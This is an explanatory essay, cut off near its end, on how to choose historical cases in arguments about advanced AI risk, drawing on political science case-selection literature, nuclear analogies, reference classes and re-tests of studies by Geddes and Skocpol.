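# How to choose historical cases when arguing about the risks of the transition to advanced AI

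## What a historical case can show in an argument about AI

An argument from history uses past episodes as evidence about something that has not happened yet. Such arguments are common in debates about advanced AI because direct evidence about the largest risks is scarce. Writers cite nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution, the internet or tobacco, and draw conclusions about how governments and companies will behave. Political scientists who compare small numbers of countries, wars or crises have much the same difficulty, because they have too few episodes to compare and the episodes differ in too many ways. Since the 1970s they have developed a literature on case selection, which covers how to choose episodes and what conclusions those episodes can support.

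In September 2024 California's governor asked a group of academics how the state should govern the most capable AI models. Their reply, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), looked back at three industries. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while they funded public statements stressing doubt. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but told the public that it was speculative. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community and left security holes that were hard to close later. On this reading of the three cases, AI developers should have to publish what they know about risks, and outsiders should check it.

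Senator Ted Cruz drew the opposite lesson in September 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a summary of his remarks at two AI events, the United States took a light-touch approach to the young internet while Europe chose "heavy-handed prior approval". Cruz said the two economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He wants light rules for AI too, and has proposed a law that would let companies ask regulators for exceptions.

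The two arguments differ over which historical episodes are relevant, and neither rests on a fact about AI that the other side denies. Both cite the internet, but they use different parts of its history and could both be right about it. Bommasani and colleagues focus on the Morris worm of 1988, a program that compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, while Cruz focuses on commercial growth.

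### Terms

Cruz's argument is the example from here on. Its general claim is that a country which regulates a new technology lightly in its early years ends up with a larger technology industry than it would have had under strict rules. The outcome, Y, is the size of the industry, and the causal factor, X, is light regulation. The cases, or historical episodes used as evidence for the general claim, are the American and European experiences with the internet. The target, or the situation the argument is meant to inform, is American policy on AI.

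Cruz also leaves the claim's population and scope conditions unstated. The population is the full set of episodes to which the claim should apply, including those that nobody has cited. If it includes cars, there is evidence against the claim, because Bommasani and colleagues report that national seat belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones. A scope condition is a circumstance that must hold for the claim to apply. A plausible one here is that the country already has the engineers and the capital to build an industry, since light rules would do little for a country with neither.

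These labels apply to an episode only relative to a claim. *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring 2004) points out that the same country can be one item of evidence or the whole population, depending on what one is arguing. For a claim about the internet laws of American states, the United States would be the population and California a case. *Case Studies* (Levy 2008) recommends asking of any historical example, "what is this a case of?" In Levy's illustration, the Cuban missile crisis is a case of both coercive diplomacy and crisis management. The early internet is a case of both insecure design and growth under loose rules, and much of the disagreement between Cruz and the California group arises because they treat it as a case of different things.

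### From the case to a pattern, and from the pattern to AI

A historical argument about AI involves two inferences, one from the cases to a general pattern and another from that pattern to AI. People usually make both at once ("look what happened with the internet"), so it is hard to tell which one a critic is objecting to.

Cruz's argument is weakest at the first step. America and Europe differed in much besides their internet rules, and Cruz himself names two drivers of the gap, technology and the shale boom in oil and gas. Judging the effect of light rules requires knowing how much of the 50% came from the technology industry, and how much of that came from the rules. A critic could believe that AI resembles the internet in every relevant way and still reject the argument on these grounds.

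The California group published a draft and received more than 60 responses, which included objections to both steps. Some respondents said that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies ever were, because they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to probe their models for faults. That is an objection to the second step, applying the pattern to AI, and it leaves the pattern itself unchallenged. Bommasani and colleagues partly concede the point, saying they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the earlier firms' motives. Other respondents complained that the cases mostly described policy successes and left out failures. That description doesn't fit tobacco, which was one of the cases, but the complaint is about the first step, so no fact about AI companies would answer it.

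The argument needs both steps, so doubts about them compound. Someone who is 70% confident that the pattern is real, and 60% confident that it would extend to AI if it were, should be about 42% confident that both steps hold. More historical evidence can raise the first number but will usually do little for the second, which depends on what AI and its developers are like.

### Five kinds of claim

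The number of historical cases an argument needs depends on the claim its first step is meant to establish, because a single case is ample evidence for some claims and almost worthless for others.

| Claim | In the regulation example | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Y is possible | A lightly regulated technology can grow into a large domestic industry | One, well documented |
| Y is frequent | Lightly regulated technologies usually do so | Many, chosen without regard to how they turned out |
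| X causes Y | Light rules make the industry larger | A contrast in X, between places or over time; several contrasts if the effect varies |
| X works through a certain mechanism | Light rules let small firms launch products that they could not have afforded to license | One or a few, preferably typical, with good records of who decided what and why |
| An option is thinkable | A government can adopt non-interference as its declared policy | One in which powerful people took the option seriously, whether or not they adopted it |

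*Possibility.* A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that influential people in the US government seriously considered giving up the American monopoly on atomic weapons, in the discussions that led to the Baruch Plan of 1946. This refutes the claim that no state with a monopoly on a decisive weapon would consider giving it up. The negotiations failed, so the episode does not show that a state can carry out such a plan.

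*Frequency.* A single case in which Y occurred is weak evidence of how often Y occurs. Let *p* be the share of the population in which Y occurs, and suppose that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first. Finding Y in one randomly drawn case raises the average estimate of *p* from 1/2 to 2/3, but the 95% interval still runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. If somebody picked the case because Y occurred in it, the estimate stays at 1/2, because such a case would have turned up whether Y was rare or common. The case then shows only that *p* is not zero.

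A handful of cases is not much better, even when they are chosen at random. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population in which a variable averaged 0.5. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009. With five cases in each, it was about 0.128. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, the standard deviation with five cases is about 0.22, so five random episodes will quite often make such an outcome look either rare or usual. Seawright and Gerring conclude that anyone limited to a few cases should choose them deliberately, for a stated purpose, but they acknowledge that generalizing from so few cases remains unreliable even then.

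Evidence that X causes Y has to show the two varying together. Gerring argues that one episode observed at one moment, with no variation inside it, is no evidence of a cause, because an infinite number of lines pass through a single point. A single country can still provide this variation if one compares it before and after a change, or compares its provinces. But when a cause only makes its effect more likely, one country's experience is a poor guide to the average effect, and several countries are needed.

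By this standard, Cruz's argument has a respectable design because it compares two places at two dates, with a difference in X between them. But it offers no way to separate the effect of the internet rules from the effects of everything else that differed. In the tobacco history, by contrast, Bommasani and colleagues concentrate on moments when regulation could have changed the result, so they are comparing what happened with an imagined past in which regulators had forced fuller disclosure. Gerring accepts imagined comparisons as a form of evidence, but half of the observations in them come from the writer's judgement, and a reader who judges differently has no record to consult.

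Close study of one episode shows a mechanism better than a large table of countries does. Levy describes the usual technique, process tracing, as following a sequence of events through time to find the links between cause and effect, including what the people involved believed and expected. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives a good example. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. After news of fission came out in January 1939, three other physicists (Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer) each saw the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep it secret. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April. On 29 April, a week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission that led directly to a weapons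 project.

The sequence suggests how voluntary secrecy breaks down when several groups reach the same idea at once and any one of them can publish. It does not prove that the articles prompted the German meeting, which could have had other causes, and it does not show how often secrecy fails this way. Seawright and Gerring recommend typical cases for this sort of work, because a case that fits the general pattern lets a researcher focus on how the pattern comes about. If close study finds no plausible link between the supposed cause and its effect, the general claim itself becomes doubtful.

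The least demanding use of a historical case is to show that an option is worth considering. Zaidi and Dafoe give "expanding the space of conceivable" political possibilities as one of their aims. Levy quotes an older remark by the historian Hugh Stretton that comparison is strongest as "a choosing and provoking, not a proving, device". Many of the brief historical examples in AI debates resemble what Levy calls plausibility probes, the historian's equivalent of a pilot study. They can show that a hypothesis deserves a proper test, but writers sometimes mistake them for the test itself.

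### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology illustrates these uses best, because it has its own body of research. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. The search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with an actual nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular AI applications.

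Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they would probably have excluded a paper concluding that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI. The 43 works can therefore show how people use the analogy, but not how often it is useful.

Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four problem areas. The first covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control, as a model for a technology that experts can see coming. The second is strategy between rival powers. Its best-known example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which each side's ability to attack the other's AI infrastructure deters a bid for dominance, much as mutual assured destruction deterred nuclear attack. The third is the design of international institutions, where the main model is the International Atomic Energy Agency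 (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The fourth is safety regulation, where nuclear power provides ideas such as requiring developers to show in advance that a risk is below a fixed threshold.

Levy's question applies to all of these nuclear examples. A physicists' pact of silence, a Cold War standoff, an inspectorate and a power plant's safety rules are cases of four different things, and evidence about one carries over poorly to the others. Hatz similarly calls the nuclear analogy "not monolithic". Readers need to know which precedent is meant when somebody cites "the nuclear precedent" for or against an AI policy.

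Hatz argues that three uses of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. Critics often dismiss the analogy because AI is general-purpose software developed mostly by private companies, while the bomb was a single weapon under state control. Even so, Hatz argues, nuclear history supplies concepts for describing strategic situations, offers lessons about what not to do, and widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since a scientist of Niels Bohr's standing proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

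The first and third of these uses are safe mainly because they claim little. The vocabulary of deterrence lets Hendrycks and colleagues state their proposal clearly, but the fact that the threat of mutual destruction deterred anyone is weak evidence that the threat of sabotage would. Bohr's appeals show that an option was thinkable. Cautionary lessons need stronger evidence because they make a causal claim, that a course of action will lead to failure.

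Hatz also collects the limits that the reviewed authors admit. Nobody can rerun a period like 1945 with one thing changed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their episode is to some extent a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They suggest putting little weight on the ending and studying instead how decision makers took in information and formed beliefs along the way, which amounts to using the case to learn about mechanisms. They also warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and that anyone who relies on those historians inherits their choice of topics.

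Hatz cites Ord for the missing counterfactual, but Ord's original is less pessimistic. Although Ord says that the process was partly a matter of chance and might not turn out the same way twice, he also calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because five powers attempted it during the war and we can compare how they fared. So the number of cases depends on the claim. There is only one case to study for the international control of atomic energy after 1945, but there are five attempts to build the bomb. These five are weaker evidence than five separate attempts would be, because they were not independent of each other. American scientists spent two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them, and Soviet spies took a great deal from both programmes.

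### Whether differences add to a comparison

Hatz argues that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology survives their differences, and that the differences sometimes make the comparison more valuable, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The main example is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Most of the reviewed works that discuss it conclude that a direct copy would not work, since inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material but cannot easily monitor software that spreads and changes quickly.

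This holds only if we know why the IAEA worked where it did. AI differs from uranium in many ways, most of them irrelevant to inspection. The difference in tangibility matters because we already assume that inspection succeeds by tracking a physical material. Even then, we can conclude that inspection would fail for AI only if tangibility is necessary for success, not just one of several things that helped. Drawing a cautionary lesson therefore takes more knowledge of causes than Hatz's account suggests.

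The argument about computing hardware is stronger. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, start from the idea that nuclear controls work by restricting a scarce physical input, and ask whether AI has one. They settle on advanced chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. The difference between software and uranium prompted the search, but the proposal rests on a similarity between chips and uranium, since both are physical inputs whose supply can be restricted. Sastry and colleagues also state the limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no direct parallel to a trained model that anyone can copy once its developer releases it.

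A difference between a historical case and AI strengthens a lesson in one situation, when a measure failed under favourable conditions and the new conditions are worse. Ord argues that even security on the level of Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking to rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI research is more international and more public than atomic research was. If that is the only relevant difference, secrecy should be harder to keep for AI than it was for the bomb, which supports Ord's argument. But that condition is hard to meet. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally of the countries it spied on, which may have made spying easier, and a difference of that kind weakens the argument.

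The IAEA example could in principle pass the same test, since the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules even with material that inspectors can weigh. But nuclear history cannot show whether the agency's successes required tangible material, because everything it safeguards is physical. Answering that question would require studying inspections and audits of intangible things in other fields, such as finance.

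## Listing the comparable cases before picking any

Seat belts count against Cruz's claim only if the claim covers cars, and Cruz never said whether it does, so each side can admit the cases it likes. The usual remedy is to write an inclusion rule, which defines what counts as a case, before anyone looks at how the episodes turned out. Cruz and a critic should be able to apply a good rule separately and get the same list.

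The rule for listing cases has to refer to things both sides can check. "Technologies comparable to AI" doesn't work, because each side would be tempted to count a case as comparable only if it supported their argument. "Technologies that a tenth of American households owned within thirty years of the first sale" is crude and leaves out a good deal, including nuclear reactors, but two people with the same reference books would mostly agree on which technologies qualify.

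An easy way to test a rule is to give it to two people who disagree about AI, along with a hundred candidate episodes, and compare which ones each person admits. Their overall rate of agreement can be misleading. If each admits ten episodes and only five are the same, they agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts, but half of each list is missing from the other.

### Unit, period and scope

Cruz's claim is about how countries treat technologies, so the natural unit is a country paired with a technology, such as the United States and the internet or Germany and cars. Using the technology alone would hide the contrast between America and Europe, which had the same internet under different rules. A smaller unit, the country-decade, helps when rules change over time. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, adopts a definition under which the causal factor stays constant within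 a case. By that definition, a country that tightens its rules halfway through becomes two cases. But smaller units add cases faster than they add independent evidence. Three decades of the American internet make three country-decades, but many of the firms that led the third had developed in the first.

The start and end of the period should follow from the claim. Cruz starts in 1993, but the claim concerns a technology's early years. A rule could define those as the ten years after the first commercial sale, for every technology. The end date has to leave time for the outcome to appear. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, and 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in 1984. Someone studying whether the public comes to accept safety rules would have counted seat belts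 as a failure in 1984, but would count them as a success today.

Scope conditions need measures that predate the outcome. For Cruz's claim, "the country had several university departments of computer science by 1985" is a usable sign that it had engineers, but "the country had a competitive technology sector" restates the outcome. Each added condition also shortens the list, and someone can always think of one more that removes an awkward case. The best protection is to require a reason for each condition based on the claim's own mechanism. A defender of Cruz who excludes cars because they are hardware should be able to explain why light rules would help software firms and not carmakers.

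### Which negative cases belong

A list of negative cases, those where the outcome didn't occur, could be endless. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) gives the example of Theda Skocpol's study of social revolutions, which did not examine the United States in 1900 or Canada in 1890, though neither had a social revolution. Under the paper's rule, the possibility principle, researchers should include a negative case only if the outcome was possible there.

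The principle answers an old puzzle in the philosophy of science. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe supports it, even though looking at shoes is not a sensible way to study ravens. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, uses Japan's Meiji Restoration as an example of a good negative case. Japan had a political crisis much like France's before 1789. On Skocpol's account, it avoided revolution because it had a developed bureaucracy and no powerful landed class to resist reform. The comparison is informative because Japan came close enough to revolution for the process to start, so a researcher can see where it stopped.

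To decide whether an outcome was possible, the researcher sets a cutoff for each suspected cause and usually requires at least one cause to be clearly present. For Cruz's claim, the list should include Japan in 1993, which had the electronics firms and capital to build a large internet industry, but not a country with hardly any telephone lines, whatever its rules were.

Including cases in which disaster was impossible distorts the comparison. Suppose that four of ten episodes with a suspected cause ended in disaster, compared with one of ten without it. Disaster was then four times as common where the cause was present. Adding 980 episodes that lacked the cause and had no chance of disaster would make it about 400 times as common. Adding instead 90 episodes that had the cause, but in which something else ruled disaster out, would lower the rate with the cause to 4%, below the 10% rate without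 it.

*Appendix F*, which explains the choice of negative cases in a study of economic nationalism and state intervention, is less strict about irrelevant cases. It argues that they only make a real relationship look weaker, so a relationship that survives them is probably stronger than it appears. The 980 episodes are a counterexample to that claim. The appendix is more convincing on the cutoffs, which it calls subjective and open to counterargument. Its author tried the median of each causal factor as the cutoff and then the average, and neither removed more than a few cases because the population was already narrow. The author then drew four cases at random from the negative cases in which the causes were strongest.

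Cutoffs cause more trouble in arguments about AI, because people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about which past disasters were possible. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether gene splicing could create a dangerous new organism, and no such organism escaped. The episode is a reassuring negative case if such an organism was possible, but irrelevant if it wasn't. Biologists may be able to settle that question, but a historian of regulation can't. It makes sense to run the argument with both a strict cutoff and a loose one, and report both results.

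There is also a reason not to treat the negative cases as one group. Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, recommends asking of each one, "What happened instead?" In Ragin's hypothetical study of electoral fraud, the countries without fraud include some where international observers prevented it and others where the government cancelled the election and imposed martial law. Among technologies that never caused a catastrophe, some were harmless, some became safe because governments restricted them, and others failed commercially before they could do damage. If the list records all of these as "no catastrophe", a successful restriction will look like evidence that restrictions were unnecessary.

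### How the rule changes the answer

The table applies three rules for which technologies to include when assessing the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. A technology's outcome counts as bad if it has killed at least a million people. The counts are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The intervals are calculated by treating every share of bad outcomes as equally likely before any cases are counted, and by treating the cases as independent.

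| Inclusion rule (illustrative counts) | Cases | Bad outcomes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.9% |
| General-purpose technologies | 25 | 5 | 20% | 9–39% |
| Technologies whose makers warned of catastrophe | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5–72% |

An optimist can cite 0.5% and a pessimist 25% without either getting a fact wrong. The results of the narrower rules also depend heavily on how people apply them. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, so the internal combustion engine is a bad outcome if deaths in ordinary use count, but perhaps not if only disaster-scale accidents do.

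The meaning of "warned" is even less clear. Nuclear physicists and molecular biologists raised their fears openly, while tobacco and oil companies kept what they knew mostly to themselves. If private knowledge counts as a warning, cigarettes and fossil fuels belong on the list. Both have killed millions, so the count becomes three in six, which doubles the share to 50%. A rule that requires public warnings leaves out the least candid industries, which may have done the most harm.

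### What can settle a dispute over the reference class

A reference class is the group of cases from which someone takes a base rate, and AI belongs to many such groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is of limited help here because the narrowest class in the table has only four members, and its interval covers most of the range.

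Some of the dispute is still factual. Once a rule is fixed, records can usually show whether a technology meets it. Evidence can also show that a broad class mixes things that behave differently. In the table, general-purpose technologies account for five of the ten bad outcomes. The other five are spread across 1,975 technologies, a rate of about 0.25%, roughly 80 times lower than the rate for general-purpose technologies. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, so anyone who accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology should stop citing 0.5%. The same kind of argument can't settle whether to use 20% or 25%, because four cases are too few.

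Another check is to calculate the rate under each rule using only cases from before 1950, then see which rate better predicts the later cases. If a rule does badly on technologies whose history we know, we have little reason to rely on it for AI.

Listing comparable cases does not help when the disagreement is about a feature that no earlier technology had. For example, someone may think AI is dangerous because it can do the work of its own developers. The argument then has to be about how that ability would cause harm.

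Averaging over classes does not avoid the problem. A forecaster who is unsure whether AI is general-purpose in the relevant sense could weight the top two rows equally and get an estimate of about 10%. Weighting them nine to one in favour of the broad class would give about 2.5%. Stating the weights usefully makes the disagreement explicit, but they are judgements about AI that can't be derived from the historical cases.

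### Cases that copied one another

The intervals in the table are too narrow if the cases influenced one another. The statistician Francis Galton raised this objection to a survey of marriage customs in 1889. He said that societies that had borrowed a custom from a common source were not separate evidence about what produces it. Cases that face the same pressure are not separate evidence either. One study that Mikkelsen discusses covers 14 members of the European Union in the 1990s, all trying to meet the same economic criteria for monetary union. A pattern found in all of them might hold only under that pressure.

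There is a standard correction for a simple version of the problem. If the outcomes of *n* cases all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent cases:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 cases are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is five here. The outcomes of general-purpose technologies probably are correlated, since the internet needed computers and computers needed electricity. If so, the 25 cases in the second row may provide little more evidence than the four in the third.

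Nobody knows the true correlation between the cases on a list like this. A rougher method is to record who copied whom, group the copies into families, and report the number of both cases and families. AI laws will soon need to be grouped this way. Bommasani and colleagues mention that Illinois and New York were both considering bills to make developers publish their safety plans and undergo yearly audits. If both states passed such laws and both went well, that would be closer to one successful experiment than two. Copies count as separate cases only when the claim is about copying, for instance that states tend to adopt the rules of whichever state moves first.

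### How two projects built their lists

The research group AI Impacts studied how often a technology leaps far ahead of its previous trend, because a sudden leap in AI would leave little time to react. It examined 38 historical trends and published the results in 2020. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier pace. But AI Impacts had picked trends partly because they seemed likely to contain a jump, which is a form of selection on the outcome, and it warned that the figure was at best an upper bound.

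Anyone who reuses a list for a new question also inherits its original inclusion rule, as happened with this one. A later AI Impacts piece looked for patterns in the first versions of important technologies, and a reader objected that its examples came heavily from the discontinuity project. The reader pointed out that computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually, and that AI might do the same. The author thought the objection was basically right, because the sample relied on technologies with a distinct first version and AI may never have one. The author also noted that the sample included penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia, neither of which had met the group's definition of a discontinuity. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, since both still have a recognisable first version.

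Bommasani and colleagues explain their choice of cases more explicitly than most. They wanted recent dealings between corporations and government that bear on transparency and early policy choices. Their evidence came from newspapers, journal articles and government documents of the time, and from later scholarship. They added three shorter examples of successful rules on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, which they say are brief only because their lessons take less space to explain.

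These reasons explain why each case is relevant, but they don't give a rule that would produce the list. One of the main cases is drawn from consumer products, a category that in the California report includes painkillers, bicycles and flashlights, but the product the report examines at length is the cigarette, which it calls "particularly egregious". The early internet fits the description poorly too, since the Defense Department built it and corporations came later.

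A rule closer to the argument would be "industries whose firms held evidence about a public risk that outsiders lacked". A critic applying it would find tobacco and oil, and would probably add asbestos and leaded petrol. The critic would also have to look for firms that promptly and voluntarily disclosed a danger, and firms whose private research was reassuring. These are the most important negative cases when arguing for compulsory disclosure, and the California report has none at comparable length.

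Bommasani and colleagues come close to stating a scope condition. They observe that a government can enforce rules on pesticides, buildings, seat belts and, largely, tobacco within its own borders, whereas computing and climate harms cross borders. Applied strictly, that condition would exclude the three success stories and tobacco, leaving only the internet and oil.

### Studying every case

If the list of comparable cases is short enough, a writer can study all of them instead of picking. In *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, Haggard, Goertz and Peh give a name to the practice of defining a claim's scope and then writing a case study of every episode within it. They found it in more than 50 works in political science, most by authors who had worked out the approach themselves and cited no literature on method.

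One example is Dale Copeland's research on trade and war. Copeland argued that great powers keep the peace when their leaders expect trade to continue, and become aggressive when they expect it to be cut off. He examined essentially every major crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, 40 cases in all, and found that economic ties had played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them. By itself, that 75% would be only a correlation. His causal evidence comes from examining what leaders believed in these cases and considering rival explanations for what they did.

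Which cases belong on the list depends on the claim. If the claim is that X leads to Y, the list should contain every episode with X. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, for example, listed 20 social revolutions and found that 15 led to durable dictatorships. Testing "light regulation produces large industries" likewise requires a list of lightly regulated technologies, including those that never produced large industries. If the claim is that Y never happens without X, the list should contain every episode with Y. Testing "no technological disaster has come without warning" therefore requires a list of disasters.

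The main drawback of covering every comparable case is that each gets less depth. Levitsky and Way treated 13 revolutions in detail and the other seven briefly, and a study of more than 70 transitions to democracy had room for no more than two pages on each. Researchers often narrow the scope to keep the work manageable. Erica De Bruin counted 266 coup attempts, far too many to study closely, but only 29 targeted governments with many armed bodies able to check one another, and 21 of those failed. Narrowing like this is legitimate if the claim is about extreme values of X, but it again lets researchers choose cases by preference, this time through definitions. Critics of Copeland's book disputed which crises should have counted. Still, a disputed definition is easier to argue about than an unexplained choice of three examples, because anyone can change the definition and recount.

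All of this assumes that someone can list every comparable case. Gisselquist points out that most advice on case selection assumes this too, although there is often no complete list of protests, new parties or ethnic conflicts. Finding out whether an episode had the cause or outcome being studied may take months of research. Many scholars admit that they chose cases for practical reasons and constructed the comparison afterwards. Arguments about AI rely on cases that are at least as hard to list, such as near-accidents, warnings inside companies and technologies that never left the laboratory.

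A provisional list is still better than none if its author records each addition and the reason for it, preferably before learning how the episode ended. Two people searching separately can also estimate how many cases they have missed. If one finds 20 cases and the other finds 15, with ten in common, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The method assumes every case is equally easy to find, but both people will tend to find the famous episodes and miss the obscure ones, so the real number missing is probably higher.

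## Choosing cases by their outcome, and the errors this causes

People who argue from history usually start with an outcome, such as a revolution or an economic boom, rather than with a list of comparable cases. They pick a few well-known instances of the outcome and look for something those instances have in common. This is selection on the outcome, and it can lead to a false conclusion even when the facts about every case are right.

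Suppose someone studies ten industrial disasters and finds that managers ignored a warning before each one. To judge whether ignoring warnings makes disaster more likely, they also need to know how often managers ignored warnings in comparable projects that ended safely. If managers did so in all the safe projects, an ignored warning doesn't help predict disaster. If they did so in only 10% of them, it is a strong sign of trouble.

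In terms of probability, learning that a case has the causal factor X multiplies the odds of the outcome Y by

P(X given Y) / P(X given no Y)

Studying only cases with Y lets us estimate the top of this fraction but not the bottom. In the example, the top is close to 1, so the fraction is about 10 if managers ignored warnings in a tenth of the safe projects, and about 1 if they ignored warnings in all of them. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, described this as collecting "only half the information needed", and then re-tested three well-known political studies on wider evidence.

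### Repressed labour and fast growth

Scholars who wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so quickly mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth. Scholars suggested that this control might have helped growth in several ways, such as by attracting foreign investors or keeping skilled labour cheap for exporters.

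To check, Geddes added the slow-growing countries. The outcome was growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The sample was Taiwan plus the developing countries in the World Bank's data, except communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so Geddes used State Department human rights reports to score each country from 1 to 4. India scored 1 because its unions chose their own leaders and strikes were legal and fairly common. South Korea and Brazil scored 3, and Syria scored 4.

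The table gives r², the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line relationship with repression accounts for.

| Countries compared | r² |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| Developing countries generally | 0.07, with a slightly negative slope |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

An East Asia specialist who looked only at the first row would have had good reason to believe the theory. Choosing cases by region came close to choosing them by outcome, because East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Sampling only famous technologies has a similar effect, since fame depends partly on how a technology turned out.

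Geddes found that slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, so the fact that the five famous cases all repressed labour was not evidence that repression caused their growth. She did not conclude that repression has no effect on growth, because a comparison of two variables leaves out other influences.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that the slow growers belong in the comparison but doubt the result. The theory was partly about exporters at any level of development, yet the third row appears to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. They would also reinterpret Chile and Argentina, which Geddes scored as repressive countries with low growth. They think powerful labour movements had helped cause economic crises in both countries, which then led to both the slow growth and the crackdown. With these changes, they think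 the correlation among the more advanced countries would be substantially positive. Both changes are defensible, but both favour the theory, and Collier and Mahoney proposed them after seeing the result. A scoring rule agreed beforehand would be more convincing.

### Military defeat and revolution

Skocpol's study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions includes negative cases, such as Japan, but not for every step of the argument. The argument begins with a foreign military threat that pushes a government into reforms the upper class opposes. If the upper class is strong enough to resist, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages can then rebel. Skocpol used negative cases to test the parts about the upper class and the villages, but not the claim that foreign pressure contributed to "virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises".

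Geddes found nine Latin American countries that had both the strong upper class and the self-governing villages, which left the threat as the factor to test. Because people could dispute how threatened a country was, Geddes counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or given up territory. She then allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

There were eight such defeats. Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. No revolution followed the other seven, which were the defeats of Peru and Bolivia in 1839 and again in 1883, Mexico in 1848, Paraguay in 1869 and Bolivia in 1903. Two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a recent defeat. Geddes thought these results cast doubt on Skocpol's argument.

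Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, used the same evidence to reach a different conclusion. Seven defeats without a revolution refute the claim that defeat always leads to revolution. But if defeat only makes revolution more likely, the right test is to compare how often revolutions happen with and without a defeat. Geddes had labelled the cases with neither a defeat nor a revolution "all others" and had not counted them. To count these cases, Sekhon divided the history of these countries into 20-year periods, and he did the count in two ways.

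| | Revolution | No revolution | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a defeat | 1 | 7 | 1 in 8 |
| No defeat, counting quiet periods in four countries | 2 | about 34 | 1 in 18 |
| No defeat, counting quiet periods in all nine | 2 | about 67 | 1 in 34 |

Revolutions were more frequent after defeats on either count, but this supports Skocpol only weakly because the difference depends entirely on Bolivia. If defeat had no effect and the three revolutions fell at random among the periods, at least one would follow a defeat 46% of the time on the first count and 28% on the second. Sekhon adds that weak states may be more likely to suffer both invasion and revolution, in which case a higher rate after defeats would not mean that defeats cause revolutions.

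Collier and Mahoney object that these countries fall outside the theory's scope. Skocpol meant it to apply only to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. Geddes gives no reason to reject these limits, so the objection seems right. But it leaves the claim about foreign threats untested. A fair test would check whether revolutions were rarer in states within Skocpol's scope that faced no serious threat.

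### Chilean inflation and the last year of the data

The third re-test concerns the choice of years. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile had let rival groups fight over income without violence, and that it would subside once they saw that nobody was winning. His figures ended in 1961. Inflation was 84% in 1955, 33% in both 1958 and 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961.

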